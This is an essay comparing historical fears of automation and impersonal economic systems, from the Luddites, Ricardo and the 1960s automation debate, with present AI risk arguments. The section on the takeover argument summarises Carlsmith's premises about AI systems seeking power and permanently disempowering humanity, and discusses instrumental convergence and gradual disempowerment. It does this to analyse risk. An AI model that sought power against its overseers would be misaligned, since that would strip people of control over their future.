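# Fears of automation and of impersonal economic systems as precursors of AI risk concerns

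## What are the earlier fears, and what do present arguments about AI risk claim?

People worried about machines and large economic systems long before they worried about artificial intelligence. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers smashed the machines that employers were using to replace them. Later writers feared that markets, corporations and government offices were no longer under human control. Researchers now raise similar concerns about AI. Some people discount the new fear because the old ones mostly look exaggerated in hindsight, while others see the similarity as a sign that the danger has been building for a long time.

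In the narrow sense, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, though the phrase is also used more loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) ranks harms by severity, from an unfair hiring decision up to existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies is one level below existential risks, among the catastrophes that allow for recovery. Losing jobs to machines is therefore not, by itself, AI risk in the narrow sense. The narrow sense also doesn't require anyone to die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers the case in which people stay numerous and well off but lose their influence over where civilisation goes and have no realistic means of regaining it.

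### Work and control

The older fear concerns work. Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine that carries it out with little or no human direction. Technological unemployment is the loss of work that occurs when machines save labour faster than new work for people appears. Everyone agrees that labour-saving machines remove some work, and nearly all the argument has been about whether other work replaces it, and how soon. As Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth recount in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist James Steuart thought in 1767 that machines would normally put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. Five years later, Thomas Mortimer wished never to see a saw mill. Economists now often study the question with a task model, in which people or machines perform the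 many tasks that produce output, and automation moves some tasks from people to machines.

The other fear concerns control. An impersonal system, such as a market, corporation or bureaucracy, produces results that no participant chose and outlasts any participant. The political theorist Langdon Winner gathered complaints of this kind in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), his label for the belief that technology has escaped human direction and follows its own course. Winner counts armies and bureaucracies as technology, along with tools and machines. He borrowed the idea mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who held that technique had come to obey only its own laws. Some versions of this idea, which can sound mystical, include a mechanism. The physicist Werner Heisenberg observed that nations with a strong technical science prevailed over others, which then had to adopt it whatever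 their own traditions. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military industry, objected to describing technology as out of control. He answered that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that the image of a runaway weapons system distracts from finding out who makes the decisions.

Either fear can be justified without the other. A mill owner who dismisses his weavers may have full control of his mill, and an economy could employ everybody while developing in a direction nobody wanted. The fears also differ in whether there is someone to blame. According to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, the Luddites wrote to officials and industrialists and protested against the employers who were driving down wages. Someone persuaded by Ellul has no particular person to hold responsible. Organisations are an intermediate case. Some of them may be group agents, meaning organisations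 that form aims and act on them in a way not reducible to the aims of any one member, and an outsider can at least bargain with an agent, which is impossible with a market as a whole.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), feared both automation and impersonal economic systems. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he predicted that automation would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He also warned against entrusting decisions to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations.

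### From 1811 to the present

- 1811: The Luddites, who took their name from a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire. The protests reached Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year.
- 1821: The economist David Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* to announce a change of mind: machinery could, after all, injure labourers as a class.
- 1872: Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a novel containing the idea that machines might conquer mankind by turning people into their organs.
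- 1904: The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought itself. Adams expected the curve to go vertical by 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call him an overlooked forerunner of the "singularity", the point at which technical progress outruns human affairs as we know them.
- 1930: John Maynard Keynes put part of the unemployment of the time down to labour-saving technique that had advanced too fast, called it growing pains, and looked ahead to a fifteen-hour week.
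- 1949: In *Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), Wiener warned the head of the American car workers' union that the factory without employees was coming.
- 1960: Wiener moved from jobs to control in the journal *Science*, with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).
- 1964: The American automation debate reached the White House. On 9 March President Lyndon Johnson proposed a national commission on the subject in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964). On 22 March the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent Johnson a memorandum that called for an adequate income for everyone as a matter of right.
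- 1977: Winner published *Autonomous Technology*, in a decade of weak growth. Mokyr and colleagues note that such worries often surface when growth flags, though the debate of 1964 came in a boom.
- 1993: The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in a paper for NASA that accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and the human desire for competitive advantage would carry technology beyond humanity as we know it.
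- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger of a superintelligent agent to a wide and influential readership.
- 2023: Leading AI researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of extinction.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, September 2025) cited measurements by the evaluation group METR in which the length of task that AI systems could complete unaided was doubling every seven months. By late 2026 the leading systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. The earlier fears now have to be compared with machines that plan and act, which neither the power loom nor the IBM checkers-playing machines that Wiener discussed in 1960 did in any comparable sense.

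### The takeover argument

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning civilisation, is the most direct continuation of the fear for jobs. The dominance doctrine concerns which state or company gets overwhelming power first. AI risk in the narrow sense belongs to the extinction doctrine, which covers two quite different accounts, one abrupt and one slow.

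The abrupt story is the takeover argument: AI systems with goals of their own could seize control from people. It depends on misalignment, a difference between what a system in fact pursues and what the people it is meant to serve want. The version most convenient for comparison comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who set out six premises about the period up to 2070. In slightly simplified form:

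- T1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make and execute plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
- T2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
- T3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
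- T4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects. (Carlsmith's yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage.)
- T5. This power-seeking, added up across systems, grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
- T6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5 per cent for all of them together. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. The argument requires an adversary, though not a single machine that rules the world or a sudden leap in ability. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A stocking frame isn't trying to spread either, and this is probably the largest difference between T1–T6 and anything the Luddites had in mind.

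T3 and T4 rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a wide range of agents will want it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that much follows from this. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Some misalignment is to be expected, such as a system slightly overvaluing green tea, but T5 requires systems that care so little about everything else that they would accept the end of human control to gain power. The usual arguments establish just the weaker kind of misalignment. Thorstad concludes only that the leading defences fall short. It would take a further argument to show that powerful systems will in fact care enough about other things to hold back.

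### Gradual disempowerment

The slow story has no villain. Gradual disempowerment is the argument that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build it from six claims:

- G1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments at present serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
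- G2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the plain fact that the systems run on human labour and thought.
- G3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift from what people want.
- G4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
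- G5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. Economic power, for example, buys policy.
- G6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to stay alive. That is an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to software. In their scenario, a society can become misaligned even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. The scenario includes both older fears, of impersonal systems and of labour displacement, but job loss matters here for a different reason, which is that workers lose influence over the people and institutions that used to need their work.

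One objection is that two centuries of automation have left most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. They point out that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. They think this stability is why things went well, and that AI threatens it. The dispute depends on whether economies and states served people because they needed them or for other reasons that would survive automation (G2). This is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has seen a society that could do without human work.

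Oil states may be the closest thing to a test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the comparison, arguing that a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' labour and has less reason to look after them. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper overstates the result. It lists Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which does not fairly describe the Gulf states. Apparently, a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes can still pay them off, at least while it needs their acquiescence.

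### Ancestors, analogies and track records

The oil state is an analogy, an earlier case that is said to work by the same mechanism as the AI risk in question. An analogy's strength depends on how closely the mechanisms match, regardless of when anyone first noticed the match.

An ancestor is an earlier work that later writers on AI risk read and drew on, directly or through others. The evidence for ancestry is historical, mostly citations. Ancestry can show where an assumption came from, but it doesn't make a claim truer or falser. Fisher and Severini, for instance, argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about the course of technological history. They argue that people who had dropped the singularity vocabulary inherited some of these beliefs from the singularity writers.

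People use the track record of earlier warnings to judge how far to trust a new one, so their judgement depends on which earlier warnings they include. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin cited with approval a union leader's forecast that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force might be enough to meet all demand. That forecast had clearly failed by 2025. It is less clear that a failed forecast about jobs should count against a warning about losing control of AI.

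In his 1949 letter, Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years, and that if a war intervened, large-scale industrial unemployment might come within two. More than a million American factory workers did lose their jobs in the first wave of automation, according to the forum post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, but over the longer run automation did not raise unemployment across the economy nearly as much as he had forecast. In 1960 Wiener also wrote that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", an early form of the worry behind T3. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites that article. His error about employment does little to weaken the later warning, because the two mostly rest on different reasoning. The jobs forecast was a guess about how industry would use cheap control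 machinery, while the 1960 warning was about machines that act faster than people can follow and carry out a badly stated aim to the letter.

The opposite case is William Mildmay, an English writer who conceded in 1765 that machinery might "destroy the necessity of labour" but recommended it anyway, because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. Mokyr and colleagues compare this reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma, in which it is irrational for each party to hold back, even if everyone ends up worse off. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument about firms that keep humans in charge while their rivals hand decisions to AI. T2 relies on similar pressures, though there is no sign that either argument came from Mildmay.

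## Were the workers who feared the first factory machines wrong?

Whether the Luddites were wrong about machines depends partly on which Luddites one means. They worked in three textile districts of England, and the machines they broke posed a different threat in each. In Nottinghamshire and nearby counties, they were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames of a type about two hundred years old. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, they were croppers, skilled men who sheared the raised surface of woollen cloth by hand, and they attacked the shearing frames that could do the job without them. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms, sometimes during food riots.

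### What they broke and what they wanted

The campaign began in February and early March 1811, according to the historian Carl Griffin in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, pulled the jack-wires out of their employers' frames and left the wires in local churches. They offered to return them if the employers paid fair prices, hired men who had served an apprenticeship, stopped paying in goods instead of cash, and gave up "cut-ups", poor-quality articles made on extra-large frames. The employers refused, and on the night of 11 March knitters smashed about sixty frames. That November a group attacked the house of a hosier at Bulwell. One of the attackers died of a gunshot, but the rest got in and destroyed every wide frame, leaving the standard ones alone.

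Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages, often on frames rented from their employer, and had no strike fund. Breaking the frames ensured that nobody could undermine a strike by continuing to work. Miners in Northumberland had burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise, though they did not object to the machinery itself.

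Hobsbawm distinguished this from real hostility to labour-saving machines, which he thought was rarer and more selective than in legend. The Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to twenty-four spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers accepted the power press with little trouble. Workers judged a machine by how it would affect their pay, employment and independence.

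This correction is persuasive for Nottinghamshire, though Hobsbawm overstated it when he wrote that the Midland attacks were not directed against new machinery at all. The wide frames at Bulwell were fairly new, and Griffin notes that they let employers replace men with cheaper female labour, so a dispute over wages could also be about machinery. The two issues are even harder to separate in Yorkshire, because the shearing frame did the cropper's job. In Lancashire, crowds destroyed about 1,000 power looms in three days in April 1826, when handloom weavers were short of work and the looms were making matters worse.

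Parliament also changed the law. In 1809 it repealed the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades, and a weavers' petition with a reported 130,000 signatures failed. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), placed Luddism at the point where the state gave up its old duty to protect trades and imposed free competition on people who didn't want it. He also objected to judging such people by whether later history proved them right, and wrote that their aspirations were "valid in terms of their own experience".

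The government treated the movement as an insurrection and deployed 12,000 troops, a larger force than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had already made unions illegal, and in 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Lord Byron asked whether ministers meant to put a gibbet in every field. The historian Matthew Smith recounts in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* that in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men within a week for an attack on a mill and the murder of a manufacturer.

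Machine-breaking sometimes worked for a while. Attacks by Wiltshire shearmen in 1802 delayed the machines there for years, and after the farm labourers' rising of 1830 threshing machines never returned on the old scale. Hobsbawm could not say how much of this the workers had caused, since many small employers also disliked the machines and were glad of an excuse not to use them.

### Ricardo's example

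David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, assured his fellow MPs in 1819 that machines left employers needing as many workers as before. He reasoned that if a machine threw stocking-makers out of work, the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would want to employ it on something else. In 1821 Ricardo withdrew this claim in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy*, written for the book's third edition. He now saw that the capital might still exist, but in a form that could not pay wages.

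His example is a capitalist who farms and also manufactures necessaries, the basic goods that workers live on. The capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is circulating capital, a stock of food and necessaries that supports his workers through the year. They produce £15,000 worth of the same goods, he consumes £2,000 as his profit of 10 per cent, and he begins again with £13,000. Then, for one year, he sets half his men to building a machine.

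| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine in use | none | none | £7,500 |
| Circulating capital, for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital at the start | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In the year the machine is built, only half the men make food and necessaries, and they produce £7,500 worth. The owner takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. He is no poorer, because he also has a machine worth £7,500. With it, a smaller workforce produces £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and pay him £2,000 again.

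In money terms, then, the owner is no better off. He gains because goods get cheaper, so his £2,000 buys more, and because whoever uses a machine first makes unusually large profits until competitors catch up. Total output, or gross produce, has halved, but he has no reason to care as long as the part left for profit and rent, or net produce, holds up. Workers depend on gross produce, and the fund that employs them has shrunk by more than half. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

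The result depends partly on its assumptions. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) reconstructed an economy in which these exact figures hold. The economy doesn't grow, and the new machine suits some of the better land but leaves farming unchanged on the poorest land in use, which fixes the rate of profit. If the machine instead makes cloth that workers wear, profit can stay at 10 per cent only when the machine is barely worth adopting. The displaced workers can also find other jobs if landlords, whose rents rise, spend enough on goods made by labour alone. In this reconstruction, a gain in rent of £8,250 a year would replace the £7,500 of lost employment. They don't conclude that the harm must be rare, since Ricardo's assumptions serve mainly to isolate it.

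Ricardo added a case that involves no machines. A farmer who employs a hundred men replaces fifty of them with horses, because the food that supported those men can feed horses that bring him a better return. Total output may rise, but less is left for the men because some of the food now goes to the horses. The fifty men have to look for work in manufacturing or domestic service unless the farmer's income grows enough for him to employ them as well.

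He did not want his argument to discourage the use of machinery. He wrote that his example had a machine appear suddenly, whereas real invention is gradual and mostly uses newly saved capital rather than the fund that already pays wages. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more each year, and those savings "must soon create a fund" larger than what the workers had lost. If Britain discouraged machines, capital would also go abroad, where it would employ no British workers, and other countries would undersell British goods. William Mildmay had made much the same argument about foreign competition in 1765.

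The argument about capital going abroad assumes, as Ricardo said openly, that capital at home must create some demand for labour because people have to build and run the machines. In a letter of June 1821 he considered the case where this was not true, and wrote that if machinery could do all the work labour now does, "there would be no demand for labor".

### Senior's reply

In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the Oxford economist Nassau Senior accepted Ricardo's logic but denied that it described anything real. He argued that the harm in Ricardo's example came from the cost of building the machine, not from its productive power, and that workers would have gained if the capitalist had paid for it out of profits or if it had produced more than it displaced. Senior did not believe there was a recorded case of an inanimate machine reducing a country's total output. After the power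 loom came into use, cotton cloth production for the home market rose from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28.

Senior did not deny that particular trades could suffer. At Birmingham he had seen a device that let one man cut the spiral groove in as many corkscrews as sixty men could before. He argued that some corkscrew-makers must have lost their jobs, but that buyers had money left over to spend on other labour, so wages had to rise elsewhere. Horses were the one exception he took seriously, because they consume what workers would have eaten. He thought this was happening in Ireland as landlords merged small tenancies into large farms, and that it caused real misery, though he expected the final result to be good.

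Senior was right about total output, and the cotton figures are a good answer to Ricardo's main example. But they are a poor answer to the weavers, whose earnings collapsed while their industry's output soared. The weavers were harmed in a way that Ricardo's figures don't describe, because they had to sell their cloth at ever lower prices in a crowded trade, and increasingly against machines. The important question for them is whether and when the compensating rise that Senior promised came elsewhere.

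### The handloom weavers

Machines had at first made the weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century but only about 300 by 1795, and weavers were needed to turn the abundant cheap yarn into cloth. Many people took up the trade, which was easy to learn and could be done at home. In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers are said to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

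The weavers' later decline is the main evidence in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024). It reports that weavers' weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while those of factory workers in cotton stayed at about 120. Adjusted for prices, weavers' income fell by more than half in those fourteen years and ended up at roughly a quarter of its peak. A parliamentary committee in 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

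These figures are rough because weavers' piece rates varied by town and season, and much of the testimony came from men petitioning for help, who had a motive to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

The power loom can't explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Most of the fall had already happened by 1820, when cotton factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving, against some 240,000 handloom weavers. The number of handloom weavers had grown from 184,000 in 1806, so more people were competing for the work. Competition increased further in 1816 and 1817, when about a third of a million servicemen discharged after the war entered the labour market. Power looms replaced most of the remaining handloom weavers in the decades after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a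 weaver at home, and the number of handloom weavers fell to about 43,000 in 1850.

Many weavers stayed at their looms for a long time, some because they wouldn't give up their independence. Thompson described a household weaving together, where people could talk, sing and eat when they chose, whereas going into the mill meant becoming a "hand". Weavers also had few other jobs to move to. Factories preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and before the 1820s they weren't expanding fast enough to take in many weavers.

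### Engels' pause

The best-known estimates for workers as a whole come from *Engels' pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described in 1845 how English industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen compared existing estimates of national output per worker with an index of real wages, meaning average earnings adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Real wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900 compared with 90 per cent.

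Allen then multiplied the average wage by the number of workers to find labour's share of national income. It fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its old level by 1900. To explain this, he built a model in which output depends on labour, capital, land and technique, and only people with property income save. New techniques made capital more valuable while it was still scarce, so the rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10 to over 20 per cent. Those profits paid for more investment. Once there was enough capital to go with the new techniques, wages rose along with output. Ricardo had similarly claimed that savings would soon restore the demand for labour, but this took several decades.

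Nicholas Crafts, who had helped to produce the output estimates that Allen used, thought the pause was much exaggerated. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculated the 46 per cent and got 39. His larger objection was that the cost of living shows what a wage can buy, but labour's share depends on how wages compare with the prices of what the country produces, and British exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper fast. Using newer data, he found that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 44 per cent, while wages rose by 27 per cent measured against the cost of living and by 40 per cent measured against output prices. By his figures, labour's share edged up from 56 per cent in 1800 to 59 per cent in 1840, and the share going to profits also rose, at the expense of landlords.

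Crafts is right about which prices the calculation needs, but Allen had also calculated the share in the prices of the time and still found a fall, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Other researchers, using different wage data, estimated that real earnings rose by 35 or 47 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Allen rejected the earlier work behind the higher figure, and Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either.

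The disagreement is mostly about who got the gains. On the wage series that Crafts kept from Allen, workers' purchasing power rose by less than 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820, so the compensating rise that Senior had promised was at best very small. Machines may not have been the cause. The population was growing more than twice as fast as the older economy could have supported without wages falling, and Crafts estimated that in earlier times such growth would have cut wages by about 25 per cent. Without new machines, the average English worker might well have been worse off, though not a weaver in Bolton.

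### What Acemoglu and Johnson take from it

Acemoglu and Johnson use this history to argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that whatever raises output per worker will eventually raise wages. The wage an employer will pay depends on how much one more worker would add to output, and a machine can raise average output while lowering that amount. Spinning machines helped workers because they created a lot of weaving work. The power loom had no such effect, since spinning was already mechanised and cheaper cloth didn't stimulate other industries enough. Wages began to rise steadily only in the later 1830s, as railways and other industries created new tasks for people.

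They take from Thompson the point that higher productivity is not enough to help workers who have no power. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law forbade workers to bargain together while employers quietly agreed not to hire workers who left each other's firms. They warn that AI used mainly to replace people may not raise wages, and that AI used to watch workers will make them less able to bargain for a share of any gains.

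Acemoglu and Johnson's account of why Ricardo changed his mind is less secure. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, when the weavers' distress was a national issue, and they say only that this likely influenced him. A later summary from the MIT Stone Center (2026) omits the "likely" and says he changed his mind after seeing the weavers' collapse at first hand. Ricardo's chapter never mentions handloom weavers, and its argument resembles one that the economist John Barton had put to him in 1817, which he rejected at the time.

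Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that the harm was a choice, because people could have developed different machines and run factories differently. Parliament did choose to repeal the old protections and hang frame-breakers, but individual mill owners had less choice. Hobsbawm observed that most capitalists first adopted new machines defensively, to avoid being bankrupted by competitors who had them. Such an owner could refuse the machines only by risking his business, and Ricardo thought a whole country was in much the same position.

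### Who was right, and for how long

The weavers were right that they were losing their living, and they never got it back. A weaver who was twenty in 1806 was about fifty before wages across the economy were clearly rising. His trade still employed at least 200,000 people in the early 1830s, but at a fraction of its old pay, and most of those jobs were gone by 1850. There is no comparable record of earnings for the knitters and croppers, so the case that they were right rests more on what they could see happening around them. Workers who feared losing their independence were also right. Higher pay eventually made factory life more bearable, but workers still could not decide for themselves when to stop for dinner.

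Fears that machines would leave too little work for people in general were wrong. Employment in cotton doubled from 168,000 in 1788 to 336,000 in 1820, and Britain as a whole had no lasting mass unemployment. The gains in pay went largely to people who were children in 1830 or not yet born. Their pay rose partly because the new industries still needed workers, and later also because workers had won the right to vote and to form unions legally.

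A forty-year-old weaver could still reasonably have wanted the looms stopped. Machine-breaking sometimes delayed new machines by ten or fifteen years, which might have been long enough to see him through most of his working life, even if a permanent ban would have made his grandchildren poorer.

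## Why did the mass unemployment predicted in the twentieth century not arrive?

By the late nineteenth century, economists had mostly stopped worrying that machines would cause unemployment. The worry returned in the 1930s, as Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth note in a post for LSE Business Review, and again in the early 1960s and around 1980. Some forecasters expected unemployment to keep growing, but the most famous expected it to pass.

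Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that people would soon hear a great deal about technological unemployment. He thought that within his own lifetime farms, mines and factories might need only a quarter of the human effort they then used. But he called this unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". If the world avoided major wars and large population growth, people in the leading countries would be four to eight times better off by 2030, and they could share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts. He dreaded the leisure, because most people had spent their lives learning to strive, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown when they no longer had to.

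Keynes was roughly right about living standards, which in most rich countries have already risen by something like the factor he gave. He was wrong about the fifteen-hour week, though hours did fall for a while. The working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, according to the economist Wassily Leontief in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). Shorter weeks and longer schooling took many millions of working hours off the labour market, so some of the predicted loss of work did happen, in a form that people welcomed. The week then stopped shrinking, and in 1977 it was still 41.8 hours.

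Keynes thought income could satisfy the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, but perhaps never their wish to be better off than those neighbours. He seems to have underestimated how long both would keep people working. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* offers a different explanation, that the well-off have taken most of the gains from higher productivity since the 1980s. That may be part of the reason, but the American factory week had stopped shrinking decades earlier, while real wages were still rising.

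### The alarm of the early 1960s

The next wave of forecasts was gloomier. Michael (1962) coined the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation* to refer to computers and automatic machinery together. He thought the new machines might differ so much in degree from earlier ones that they differed in kind. He expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would think as well as most middle-level employees who were "supposed to 'use their minds'". His examples included a $2,500 robot arm that oiled clock bearings, eight at a time, at an Illinois factory.

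The car workers' and steelworkers' unions had already lost 378,000 members between them in six years, according to *Labor Convention*, Wagner's report from a meeting of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The federation's president, George Meany, told the delegates that automation was "rapidly becoming a real curse to society" and asked for a 35-hour week and higher hourly pay.

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution turned this alarm into an economic argument in a memorandum to President Johnson. Its signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling. The committee argued that computers and automatic machines could produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. Because most people depend on wages to buy goods, the displaced workers would be unable to buy what the machines made, and factories would sit idle too.

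The committee thought automation had already begun to cause mass unemployment. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. Including people who had given up looking, the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. It concluded that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken", so it wanted everyone to have a right to an income, replacing the existing patchwork of welfare payments. It also proposed public works, cheap housing and government licences to control the pace of automation, but warned that even large public investment would probably not bring full employment.

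The signers knew the usual reply, that a government can create jobs by raising total spending. They answered that raising demand fast enough had proved impossible. This claim could be tested sooner than the rest of their case.

### The commission's answer

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Johnson had asked Congress to create, published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. The commission's fourteen members included Walter Reuther, the union leader whom Wiener had warned in 1949, and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers. The New York Review of Books pointed out that only two of the members were economists, one of whom was Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on growth.

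The commission first checked the productivity figures for signs of a technological revolution and found a moderate acceleration. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year before 1947 and by 3.2 per cent a year since. Outside farming, the growth rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

The commission then explained that, to keep unemployment level, output has to grow as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. For the years ahead, it expected productivity to rise by about 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3 or 0.4. Output would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to stop unemployment rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by 2.4 per cent a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. It therefore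 concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the unemployment on "passive public policy".

The claim that nobody could raise demand fast enough proved wrong within two years. The government had begun cutting taxes in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.1 per cent when Congress created the commission to 4.0 per cent when the commission finished writing. By the month of publication it was 3.8 per cent, according to Conversable Economist (2014).

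Military orders for the Vietnam War were adding to demand by then, which complicates this a little, and "The Triple Revolution" had argued that weapons and space spending was already hiding much of the unemployment. But an order for trucks creates jobs whether the buyer is an army or a haulage firm. Even if one objects to what the government bought, the hiring still shows that employers had uses for the workers.

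The commission looked only ten years ahead, so it could not rule out that the mass unemployment the committee feared would arrive more slowly. By 1982 this seemed to be happening. Unemployment had passed 10 per cent, and for more than a decade each recovery had left it higher than the one before. Unemployment then fell, and it has stayed below its 1982 peak except in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses.

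The commission was concerned about the people who lost out. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 per cent in seven years. The number of people working in farming had dropped from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many black farm workers had reached the cities just as factories were cutting the jobs they could have done. The commission recommended creating 500,000 public jobs initially. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose income is below a set level. The commission rejected the committee's prediction that work would end, but it too wanted a floor under incomes, because higher productivity had made one affordable.

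### Where the new jobs came from

Government spending can fill a gap in demand, but it doesn't explain why employers went on needing people for so many decades. Part of the reason is that labour-saving machines make things cheaper. Leontief liked the example of a telephone exchange where automatic switchboards gradually replace all 1,500 operators. His example holds the number of calls constant, but people usually make more calls when calls get cheaper. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how some observers in the eighteenth century expected canals to put horses out of work, since a horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo along a canal as on a road. But cheap transport brought so much new traffic that the demand for horses held up or grew.

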